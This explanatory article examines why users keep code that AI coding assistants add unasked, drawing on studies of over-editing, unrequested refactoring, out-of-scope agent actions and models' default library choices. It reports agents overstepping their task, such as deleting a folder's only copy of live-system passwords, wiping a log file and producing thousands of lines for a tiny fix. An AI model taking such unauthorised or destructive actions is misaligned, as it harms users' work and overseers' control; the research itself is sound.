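# Why users keep what coding assistants add without being asked

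## What counts as an unrequested addition, and what it means to keep one

A coding assistant is an AI tool that writes or edits program code for a user. The simplest kind, autocomplete, proposes the next few words or lines while a programmer types. Chat assistants answer questions and produce code in conversation, and the programmer decides what to carry over into the project. A coding agent takes a task in ordinary language, reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results, repeating this over many steps. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents by what they can do by themselves, which is whatever a human developer could do with the same task description. In Anthropic's *best practices* guide for its agent Claude Code, users describe the goal and then watch, redirect "or step away entirely".

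Coding assistants often add more than the user asked for. Agents have the most room to do so, partly by design. GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes* contrasts an edit mode, which rewrites only the lines the user specifies, with an agent mode, which looks for additional changes "that may be required" and applies them across the project. This is useful because changing one function can easily break the code that calls it, but "may be required" can cover many kinds of changes.

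Most of the extras are small, such as another check, a library or a tidier name. They matter because they are repeated so often. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites a dataset of 932,791 pull requests (sets of changes proposed for a shared project) that agents had written in 116,211 projects by August 2025. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) logged almost 18,000 sessions of open-source developers who had agreed to the recording, and agents wrote 55.3% of the code lines those developers committed. A thousand programmers picking a date format for themselves would make varied choices, some of them for a reason, but if one model picks for all of them and nobody objects, a lot of software can end up with a property that no person decided on.

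### From a request to merged code

Take an invented example. A user runs a small web application that lists customer orders in a table, and types: add a button that exports this table as a CSV file. (CSV stands for comma-separated values, a plain-text format that spreadsheet programs can open.) The agent builds a button that works. Along the way it also

- adds a date filter, so that people can export only the orders from a chosen period;
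- adds retry logic, which attempts the export three times before it reports an error;
- installs a new dependency, meaning a third-party library that the program now needs, to write the CSV format;
- renames an existing helper function from `fmtRows` to `formatTableRows` in the six files that use it;
- puts quotation marks around any cell that contains a comma.

The user first meets all this as a diff, the display of lines added and removed. VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, a guide to Microsoft's code editor, shows removals in red and additions in green. In plain text a minus and a plus do the same job, so one of the places where the rename appears might look like this:

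```
- const rows = fmtRows(table.data);
+ const rows = formatTableRows(table.data);
```

The user accepts or rejects the changes shown in the diff, then makes a commit, which records the current state of the files in the project's history, usually with a program called Git. On a shared project, the user then opens a pull request, which other developers read and comment on. If they approve, somebody merges the change into the main version that everyone builds on.

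How much the user decides along this path depends on the tool. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the agent's pending edits are already on disk when the review starts, so the application runs with the date filter before anyone has approved it. The user can press Keep or Undo for one change, a whole file, or everything. Staging the files (marking them for the next commit) counts as Keep. An older session type, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, can keep edits automatically after a set time. Other session types show diffs but have no Keep or Undo buttons, so an edit stays unless the user changes or removes it. Changes that the agent makes through terminal commands or scripts don't appear among the pending edits, but the user can find the changed files in Git.

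So a line can get from the agent into a commit without anyone having made a decision about that line.

### Features, elaborations, default choices and out-of-scope actions

An unrequested addition is anything in the result that the user did not ask for and that the request did not require. The date filter is the clearest example. It is an unrequested feature, meaning something new that people can use but that the export works well without.

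The retry logic is an elaboration because it extends the requested part itself, as do extra input checks, options, comments and tests. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers a sample instruction against this habit. The instruction limits the model to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary" and rules out, among other things, error handling for situations that cannot occur. Anthropic describes the habit for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, and advises developers to test such advice before applying it to another model. Whether the retries are clutter depends on whether the server ever fails to answer, which the user is more likely than the agent to know.

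The CSV library, by contrast, is a default choice, meaning a decision that the task forces and that the model makes because the user did not. Something has to write the file, whether hand-written code or one of several libraries. The file name, column order and text encoding are default choices as well. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". A default choice can arise even when the open detail does not seem essential to anyone at the time.

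In practice, users can't avoid default choices by specifying everything, because a request that settled every detail would more or less be the program. Yang and colleagues also found that models' accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list in the prompt grew. The agent could ask instead, but Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and few people want to answer many questions about a small detail. A workable rule is the one in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark whose prompt instructs the coding agent to choose a reasonable implementation for unspecified details but not to "invent additional mandatory rules". An agent can avoid adding unrequested features, elaborations and out-of-scope actions, but it has to make default choices.

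Default choices also change between model versions. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 from 2024. Across updates, 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated regressed by more than 20%, almost twice the share among stated ones. Their tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, so it is a plausible inference, not a finding, that the same happens when models write programs. The same request for a CSV button may bring in a different library next year.

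Whether an addition counts as unrequested also depends on the project. If the order-tracking application already had a library that writes CSV, the assistant did not have to choose one, so a second library is an unrequested addition.

The renamed helper is an example of an out-of-scope action, which is something an agent does to files, settings or systems beyond the task it was given. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an action that lies outside everything the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something in the environment or reads from a location marked in advance as sensitive. The rename is out of scope even if the agent carries it out flawlessly in all six files, because the user never authorised it. When the agent changes more existing code than a correct fix needs, this is usually called over-editing.

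*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) classifies such edits by whether the requested code mechanically requires them. A new helper function that the export button calls would be required, and so would an import it uses. Renaming an old helper would not be. The invented agent's rename is realistic, since *Agentic Software Engineering* lists variable renaming among the tidying changes that agents frequently make.

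Out-of-scope actions can also reach well beyond the code. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Qu and colleagues document them at the level of code, files and the surrounding system. One scenario asks for a casual clean-up of a folder with five files, two of which are rubbish. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on real open issues. In one session the agent ran tests that the developer had not requested, and the run deleted the log file the developer was reading, which an Undo button for code edits would not restore.

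The quotation marks around cells with commas are the borderline case. The user never mentioned them, but without them a customer name like "Smith, Jones & Co." would be split across two columns, and a reasonable user who asks for a CSV file is asking for one that opens correctly. The quotation marks are therefore "clearly necessary" in Anthropic's sense and implicitly authorised under the definition by Qu and colleagues, which makes them part of the request. Greying out the button while the table is empty would be harder to classify, because some users would consider it part of the job and others would want to be asked first.

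Researchers draw these lines in different places, which makes their counts hard to compare. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving agents, has a category of "unrequested changes" that covers edits to unrelated files as well as any change that doesn't align with the user's intent, so it could include an unlucky choice of library. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has separate labels for agents that exceed the request, agents that wrongly fill gaps in a vague request, and habits that override a stated wish. The second label applies when a developer asks for pagination and gets a page that scrolls forever, and the third when an agent adds edge-case checks to a script the developer asked to keep minimal. An override of the third kind is not a default choice, because the developer had already said what they wanted.

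### Acceptance, retention and survival

"Keeping" an addition can mean three things. Acceptance means the user lets a proposed change into the working code. Retention is the share of the assistant's code still present when the user commits the work. Survival is how long code stays unmodified after it is merged.

Suppose the user who asked for the CSV button presses Keep for everything, tries the page, finds the date filter confusing and deletes it before committing. The user accepted the date filter but did not retain it. The retry logic is committed with the rest, and five months later a colleague investigating a slow export removes it. The user accepted and retained the retry logic, and it survived for five months.

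Accepting a suggestion is the weakest sign that a user approves of it. When Kumar and colleagues classified the minute-by-minute activity of the developers they studied, they needed a category for accepting a suggestion without having checked or understood it, while planning to check it later.

The names of measures in the literature can be misleading. Baumann and colleagues report a "coding efficiency" of 59.4%, the share of everything the agent wrote that reached a commit, and a "code survival rate" of 65.4%, which excludes lines the agent itself had already overwritten. Both measurements stop at the commit, so they describe retention, not how long the code lasted afterwards. They also cover all of the agent's code, requested or not, so a session could match the average exactly whether the user kept all of the date filter or none of it.

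### Three reasons for keeping something

A user may keep the retry logic because they welcome it. One developer told Kumar and colleagues that the agent had "anticipated what I wanted to do", while another in the same study rejected the excess and wrote a new prompt asking for only the original change.

A user may also keep an addition because they never noticed it. A rename that touches six files makes a diff long, and a few lines of retry logic are easy to miss in it.

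The user may also have seen the addition and not much liked it, but decided that removing it wasn't worth the effort. That effort probably varies with the addition. A date filter tends to sit in its own block of code, and one click on Undo may remove it. Retry logic wraps around the export call, so removing it means reading the code, editing it and testing the button again. Tang and colleagues noticed that developers stepped in themselves more often after overreach than after other kinds of failure, and suggest that reverting excess work by hand is easier than describing the rollback in a prompt.

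Older research on the default effect and automation bias bears on these reasons. The default effect is that people end up with an option more often when they get it by doing nothing than when there is no default and they must actively choose. It would mostly work through effort and indifference. Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output, in which people follow wrong advice or miss what the system did not flag. It would mostly work through what people fail to see.

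You can't tell from the finished program which of the three reasons led a user to keep an addition. Baumann and colleagues found that users committed 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the human wrote part of it. They say the higher rate could mean that the agent's output was closer to what users wanted or that users checked it less carefully.

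Conversation logs have a related gap. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent, and they counted one only if the developer sent a message that corrected or rejected the work or reported a failure. Their first pass produced 29,896 candidates, and a second pass discarded 13,778. About 15% of the discarded candidates, some 2,060 cases, were actions that the analysing model had flagged as unrequested but that no developer visibly objected to. Presumably some of those developers were pleased, some never looked, and some didn't bother to object. Others may not have kept the extra code at all, but deleted it by hand without saying so.

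## How much models add beyond the request

Conversation logs don't show the additions that nobody complains about, so a count of what models add has to start from the code. The count also needs a baseline, but for most requests nobody can say exactly how much code was enough. A CSV button might take fifteen lines in one application and fifty in another, and two good programmers would write it differently even in the same application.

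Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, deliberately put bugs into working programs so that they would know the smallest change needed to fix each one. Like other benchmarks, theirs measures what a model produces but doesn't measure how much of it a user would keep.

### Bugs with a known smallest repair

They started with 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. They injected one or two small faults into each reference solution, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a list position off by one, and used the broken version only if it failed the original tests. The functions average 10.4 executable lines. Half of the known repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines.

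To compare two versions of a function, Zhu and colleagues count the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, which is the Levenshtein distance. Dividing it by the number of tokens in the longer version gives a distance d between 0 and 1. The excess edit distance is then

```
E = d(model output, faulty code) − d(known repair, faulty code)
```

Suppose the order-tracking application has a function that should add tax to a price but subtracts it:

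```
total = price - tax
return total
```

The faulty code has seven tokens. The known repair replaces only the minus sign, so its distance from the faulty code is 1/7, or about 0.14. If a model replaces the minus sign and also puts `if tax is None: tax = 0` in front, it replaces one token and inserts eight. The longer version has 15 tokens, so its distance is 9/15, or 0.60. The excess is 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46, compared with 0 for a model that changes only the sign.

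E measures all over-editing, not just additions, because rewriting old code raises it too. Comments don't affect E because Zhu and colleagues remove them first. They also compute E only for repairs that pass the tests, since a model that returned the broken function unchanged would otherwise get an excellent score.

One of the functions had an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests, so none of the extra code is needed to pass them. A user might still want some of it, since five tests cover little of what a program has to handle. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60,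 so the task doesn't require a long answer.

### How large the excess is

Across 50 settings, where a setting is one model with or without a reasoning phase before its answer, the mean excess was 0.195. Very roughly, the models made unneeded edits to a fifth of the function. The models differ a lot, as these results from Zhu and colleagues for eight models in reasoning mode show:

| Model | Tests passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Excess, when asked to preserve the code |
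|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 0.228 |

The averages also don't show how much the excess varies between repairs. In a larger run with 2,000 broken functions, five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs. About a third of these were no bigger than the known repair, and another sixth exceeded it by 0.1 or less. But 530 repairs, or 6%, exceeded it by 0.5 or more.

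Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label what the model had done in each passing repair, allowing more than one label per repair. Among the 530 largest repairs, 64% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the code, and 24% added features such as plots or reports. When each size group is weighted by its number of repairs, about a quarter of all 8,195 passing repairs added defensive checks and about 12% added features.

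Roughly a fifth changed the function's output or side effects in a way the tests didn't catch. In one of these, the original function wrote its measurements one per line, but GPT-5.5's repair wrote them as a single array, which could break other programs that read the file. This share is the least certain of the set because five models that independently labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category.

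Human judgments mostly agree with the measure. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. When a majority preferred one repair, they chose the one with the lower excess in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and in 96.9% for faithfulness to the original. Separately, one annotator reviewed 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear ones, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). If that one annotator judged well, about one in six high scores went to a legitimate fix.

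Part of the excess may come from the wording of the request. The plain version ends with "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably take "complete" as asking for more than a fix.

### What makes the edits smaller

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve existing code. When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the same request, the excess fell in all 50 settings, and its mean dropped from 0.195 to 0.131. Two thirds of the excess remained. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, and a score for added complexity, which counts extra branches, nesting and similar features, fell by 26.6%. Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. Asking Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to change no more than three lines cut its excess from 0.123 to 0.024, while its pass rate stayed at 79%.

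Letting the model reason first helps less reliably. Under the plain request, it made edits slightly smaller for most of the models Zhu and colleagues compared, but slightly larger for Claude Opus 4.7. When the request included the preservation clause, DeepSeek V3.2 made larger edits with reasoning than without. Using a larger model doesn't reliably help either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, bigger models fix more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 to 0.127 between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

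Training works better than either, provided it is the right kind. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on broken functions and then tested it on 20 types of fault that the training had not included. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the known smallest repairs, its pass rate was 93.2% on familiar faults but 45.8% on unfamiliar ones. Its score on a general coding test also fell, from 32.6% to 17.7%.

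In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, a formula scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here, a failed repair scored −0.2 and a passing repair scored 0.1 − E, where E is the excess, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one. Despite this harsh penalty, the trained model passed 78.2% of the unfamiliar tasks with a mean excess of 0.050, and its general coding score held up at 33.2%. A third method, which trains the model to prefer the smaller of two passing repairs, gave a similar pass rate but left an excess of 0.092 and lowered the general coding score by 4.6 points.

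The trained model also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language not used in the training. It edited an average of 35 tokens per repair, down from 52 before the training, though it fixed only about 7% of the bugs in both cases.

### Compared with what people write

For most real tasks, nobody knows the smallest possible fix, so researchers compare the agent's patch (its set of changes) with a reference solution. This is a looser baseline because human developers also make changes nobody asked for.

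Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, ran six agent set-ups on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 1,083 of the tasks. The size of its patches relative to the reference solutions depended on the benchmark. They were larger on FeatBench, smaller on FeatureBench, and about equal on the other three. FeatBench gives the agent no hints about which functions to write, which leaves more room to improvise. On FeatureBench, comments and documentation make up a third of the reference solution, and an agent can pass the tests without restoring them.

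Shayanfar and colleagues also counted the files that each successful patch changed. The count was close to the reference patch's in 17% of successful runs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 54% for Opus 4.6. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, 60% to 70% of successful runs changed more than twice as many files as the reference did. Each model solved a different subset of the tasks, so these figures can't establish that bigger Claude models change fewer extra files.

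Opus 4.6 has the lowest excess of all 50 settings in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, yet it is one of the two models Anthropic warns developers about for overengineering, including creating extra files. A ten-line function with one bug offers little opportunity to create extra files, so a model that adds little there may still add much more when it has a whole project to work in. The benchmark probably understates what agents add in ordinary use.

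In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied tangled refactoring in full projects. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, and it is tangled when it is mixed into a change with another purpose, like the renamed helper in the CSV example. They examined 3,691 patches that three agents, each running twelve different models, wrote for 128 issues in Java projects. None of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring.

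The agents mixed unrequested refactoring into their patches less often than people did. At least one of these "tangled" refactorings appeared in 21.4% of the agents' patches, compared with 36.7% of the human patches for the same issues. The agents' patches contained 0.66 of them on average, and the human patches 1.75. The models date from 2024 and 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are among the newest), so today's agents may behave differently.

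The agents made fewer refactorings, but many of these may still have been unnecessary. Tian and colleagues had two models judge whether each one was needed to resolve the issue. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated 46% as unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 58% as unnecessary. Depending on which model judged them, 11% to 15% of all the agents' patches contained at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring. The study didn't test human refactorings this way, so it doesn't show whether they were better justified.

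Tian and colleagues found that agents' patches with a tangled refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling than patches without one, after adjusting for task difficulty, patch size and other factors. They found no significant difference in the odds of resolving the issue.

Averages like these give little information about rare disasters. Tian and colleagues also describe a case from a public project in which the issue required removing three lines of dead code, but the agent produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. In another case, the task was to raise a timeout in an unreliable test, and a developer eventually told the agent that "defensive coding is not required in test code".

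### Actions outside the task

An agent can also go beyond its task in ways the diff doesn't show, for instance by deleting a file that version control doesn't track. Qu and colleagues built a benchmark, OverEager-Gen, to measure such out-of-scope actions on ordinary, harmless requests. In one experiment, they gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user permitted. When Claude Code ran on the model GLM-4.6, it took an out-of-scope action in 17.1% of runs without the statement and 0.0% of runs with it. When it ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the shares were 15.8% and 3.9%.

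These 76 tasks were hand-picked. When Qu and colleagues also randomly varied the prompt style, folder contents and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope explicitly can matter a great deal in some situations, but 17 points is closer to an upper limit than to a typical benefit.

The software around the model seems to matter more. Across all 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 acted out of scope in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that in this set-up asked before continuing. Qu and colleagues scored the runs with fixed rules. A human check of 50 runs found no out-of-scope actions that the rules had missed, but about a quarter of the rules' flags were false alarms.

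*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher overall rate, with out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on benign tasks across four agents and five models. Its method is good at finding weaknesses because it steers each agent towards the kinds of scenario in which that agent has already acted out of scope, and adds small nudges to the prompts or files. For the same reason, the rate is unsuitable for estimating how often agents do this in normal work.

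The rates ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. Agent software explained 56% of the variation, and the model explained 21%. OpenHands, the most cautious agent in the earlier benchmark, had the highest rate in the later one. This reversal could be due to the different models or to the scoring, since Qu and colleagues now also count files that the agent adds or deletes without being asked. Both studies support the claim that the agent software matters, but they provide little basis for ranking the products.

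### Newer models

The newest models Zhu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic has released several models since, and its documentation for them describes the tendency but gives no rates. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can widen a task by adding steps nobody requested or by applying its own view of what the task should be. It also says that the documents the model writes to disk are often longer than those of earlier models. The guide suggests instructing the model to mention a better approach in one sentence and then carry on with the task as asked.

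In its guidance on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic offers much the same sample instruction as for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It also says that the model "stays in scope" on financial analysis, spreadsheets and similar office work, though this may not be true of code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* also covers scope. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals.

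Models newer than the ones Zhu and colleagues measured probably still add more than users request, since a vendor would otherwise have little reason to publish a remedy. Whether the habit has become weaker or stronger is unknown, and ordinary test scores won't settle it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. If those evaluations score only whether the code works, they would not detect a change in the amount of code.

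### Why models add

The same models make smaller repairs when the request includes one extra clause, and those repairs pass slightly more tests, so lack of ability is not the main reason they change more than they need to. Zhu and colleagues also trained most of this restraint into Qwen3-4B by adjusting only a small add-on to the network, without changing the original weights. They take this as a sign that minimal editing is a preference the model can learn rather than a new skill.

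The reward used in training can affect how much a model adds. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B only for passing tests, its working repairs had a mean excess of 0.189. Adding a penalty for excess edits reduced this to 0.050. Tests don't detect an unneeded input check, so a reward based only on tests gives the model no direct reason to leave it out. The experiment covered one small model, though. It shows that such a reward leaves bulky edits in place, but not that it creates them, and it doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic train their products.

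When models were asked to add less, the pass rate rose in 40 of the 50 settings. It should have dropped if the additions were rescuing repairs that would otherwise fail. At least for short functions, this is evidence against the idea that models learn to add checks because checks occasionally rescue a repair.

Zhu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the model treats a request for a repair as a request for robust code. They point out that when a tiny bug makes a function cut a list at the wrong place, the programmer may have mistyped a number or may never have thought about edge cases. A model that responds as if the second were true will start adding checks. Bugs of this kind produced the largest excess, 0.353, even though the models fixed 87% of them. This fits the explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

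Tian and colleagues suspect that models refactor unasked because they learn from public code, in which developers constantly mix tidying with other work. They cite earlier research in which only about half of the code in bug-fixing commits contributed to the fix. Imitation may well play a part, but it can't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Their most common refactoring was to name intermediate results, whereas people most often split long functions into smaller ones. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro also refactored in 11.5% of its patches and its reasoning counterpart in 24.9%, although the two may well share much of their training data.

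Two more explanations are plausible but remain conjecture for code edits. Models may have picked up a general bias towards solving problems by adding rather than removing. Or the people who rate answers during training may prefer fuller ones, which would push models towards fuller code. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues tested these ideas. The closest evidence on the second comes from the three developers who compared pairs of repairs. They almost always found the smaller edit easier to review and more faithful to the original, but nobody asked them which repair they would rather have received.

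## What models choose when the request is silent

The influence of models' default choices, such as which library to use for writing a CSV file, depends partly on how much those choices vary. Users who keep the defaults end up with similar software if models nearly always choose the same things, but with different software if models spread their choices over many libraries, services and designs. Most research on this counts what models pick, and very little of it examines what people then did with those picks.

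### How a gap becomes a line of code

A language model writes a program one token at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible option, given the request, the project files it has read and the code so far, and the software draws one. Suppose the model has just written `import` at the top of a Python file. If the user named a library, or the project already uses one, that name will usually get most of the probability. Otherwise the probabilities reflect what tended to come next in the training data and whatever later training reinforced. Once the line reads `import pandas`, the code below it will use pandas too, so one draw can determine which library fifty lines of code use.

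Sampling can also exaggerate a majority. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two libraries have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first appears in 60% of programs at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the values become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling, and the first library appears in 69% of programs. Close to T = 0, it appears in nearly all of them.

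Temperature isn't the main reason models keep making the same choices. Twist, Harman and colleagues varied it between 0 and 1.5 for two models in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025). GPT-4o-mini's choice of programming language became slightly more varied at the top of the range, but Qwen2.5-Coder's did not.

### Libraries and languages

Twist and colleagues tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024. For the library experiment, they used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, the same collection Zhu and colleagues took their functions from. None of the task descriptions named a library from the reference solution. They had each model answer every task three times and instructed it to import at least one external library.

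NumPy, a library for numerical work, was the most clearly overused. Depending on the model, the reference solution did not use NumPy in 35% to 45% of the tasks where the model imported it. A reference solution is only one way to solve a task, so the import may still have been useful, but some of these tasks need little more than an average of a few integers, which Python can calculate without NumPy. The instruction to use an external library doesn't explain the result. When Twist and colleagues dropped it for two of the models, those models used the same libraries about as often. Only an instruction to stay with Python's standard library "unless strictly necessary" clearly reduced their use.

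Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries. Twist and colleagues consider this very few, given that more than 7,000 Python libraries passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the reference solutions use only 34, so the tasks left little room for variety. The paper's comparisons of competing libraries are more convincing. The data library pandas appeared in 58% of tasks, and Polars, a newer and fast-growing alternative, in none. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask and 9% used FastAPI.

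The preference for Python was even stronger. On tasks that named no language, the models used it 90% to 97% of the time. Twist and colleagues also requested starter code for five projects to which Python is poorly suited, such as a trading platform that has to react with minimal delay. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust.

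When the models were asked separately to rank the best languages for the same projects, their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. GPT-4o-mini wrote every version of the trading platform in Python, but when the prompt told it to list suitable languages first, it wrote every version in C++. A user can therefore infer little from a model's default about what the same model would recommend if asked.

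The size of such a preference depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, examined probabilities in ten open code models. When prompts forced a choice of language at a known point, the models separated Python sharply from other languages, and fine-tuning them to follow instructions increased this separation. After ordinary instructions with no language label, most of the models they measured still leaned towards Python, but only slightly. This may be partly because the next token after an ordinary instruction often isn't code yet.

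Python was also less dominant in real conversations. For *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) collected 82,843 ChatGPT conversations containing code, from April 2023 to May 2024. When the user's first message named no language, Python made up a little over a third of ChatGPT's code, followed by Bash, C++, HTML and JavaScript. Many of these users probably implied a language without naming it, for instance by asking for a web page.

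Some users then asked for a different language, most often Python, with C++, C and Java also common. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suspect that the users' requirements or preferences had changed. They don't report what share of users asked for a switch, so it's unclear how many accepted the default. The models were early ones, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### What Claude Code and Codex pick

The most detailed figures on current agents come from Amplifying, a company that measures how often coding agents choose a product. It sells the findings to makers of developer tools, along with advice on getting their products chosen more often. Its business depends on customers believing that agents' choices matter, which is a reason to be more sceptical of its conclusions than of its counts.

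Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran Claude Code on four small starter projects. They wrote 100 open-ended prompts in 20 categories, none of which named a tool, and collected 2,430 responses from three models. In 2,073 of these they could identify one main pick. Amplifying later repeated the prompts with newer models in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The percentages below are shares of the identifiable picks in each category:

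| What the project needed | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Running tests and releases automatically | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Ready-made interface components | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Hosting | Vercel, 77% | Vercel, 50% |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
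| Logging users in | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Switching features on and off | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

Choices for payments and automatic testing are nearly unanimous, though Fable 5 made only 21 payment picks, all of them Stripe. In other categories, the choice depends on the project. For hosting, the February models always picked Vercel for the two JavaScript web projects but usually picked Railway for the Python one. The preferred tool in a category can also change within months. Twist and colleagues had found that models strongly favored old, established libraries, but Claude Code never made Redux its main pick, although Redux has long been a standard way to manage data in web interfaces.

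Claude Code also often wrote the component itself. Custom code was a common answer in 12 of the 20 categories and made up 12% of all picks in February. Its share rose from 11% for Sonnet 4.5 to 21% for Fable 5. When asked to add caching to the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, while Fable 5 wrote a small cache and explained that Redis could replace it later. All 16 of Fable 5's custom caches came with a note like this. A user who reads the note at least learns that there was a choice, which a bare `import` line doesn't show.

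In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), Amplifying put the same questions to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3. The two agents had the same most frequent pick in 7 of 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code. They differed most visibly on their makers' products. Codex recommended Statsig, a feature-testing tool OpenAI had bought, in 27% of responses in its category, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code picked Bun, a JavaScript runtime Anthropic had bought, in 63% of 30 responses, and Codex in 13%. Amplifying calls these gaps correlational, since differences in documentation or training data could produce them without any intent.

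These surveys have two weaknesses as evidence about silent requests. First, they mix instructions such as "add user authentication" with questions such as "i need a database, what should i use". A user who asks the question has noticed the decision and wants advice, whereas a user who gives the instruction may not know there is anything to decide. Second, Claude Code labelled its own responses. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 answers labelled as custom code, about 80% of the labels were correct.

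No user in these surveys decided whether to keep what the model chose. Ong and Vikati write that "the tool it picks is the tool that ships", but their script restored the project to its original state after every prompt, so the percentages only describe what Claude Code offers.

### Services that cost money

Some default choices cost the user money. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) studied seven older models on 30 kinds of task for which programs usually rely on an outside service or library, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider appears equally often and approaches 1 when one provider appears every time. The median was 0.80. With ten providers, the index would be 0.80 if one appeared in 90% of the programs and the other nine shared the rest equally. For speech recognition, 98.6% of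 DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google.

Market share explains only part of this. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%. The models used Amazon in just over 30% of their cloud-hosting programs and Azure in 2%. However, the prompt asked for "open-source services", an odd request for cloud hosting that may have skewed the models' choices.

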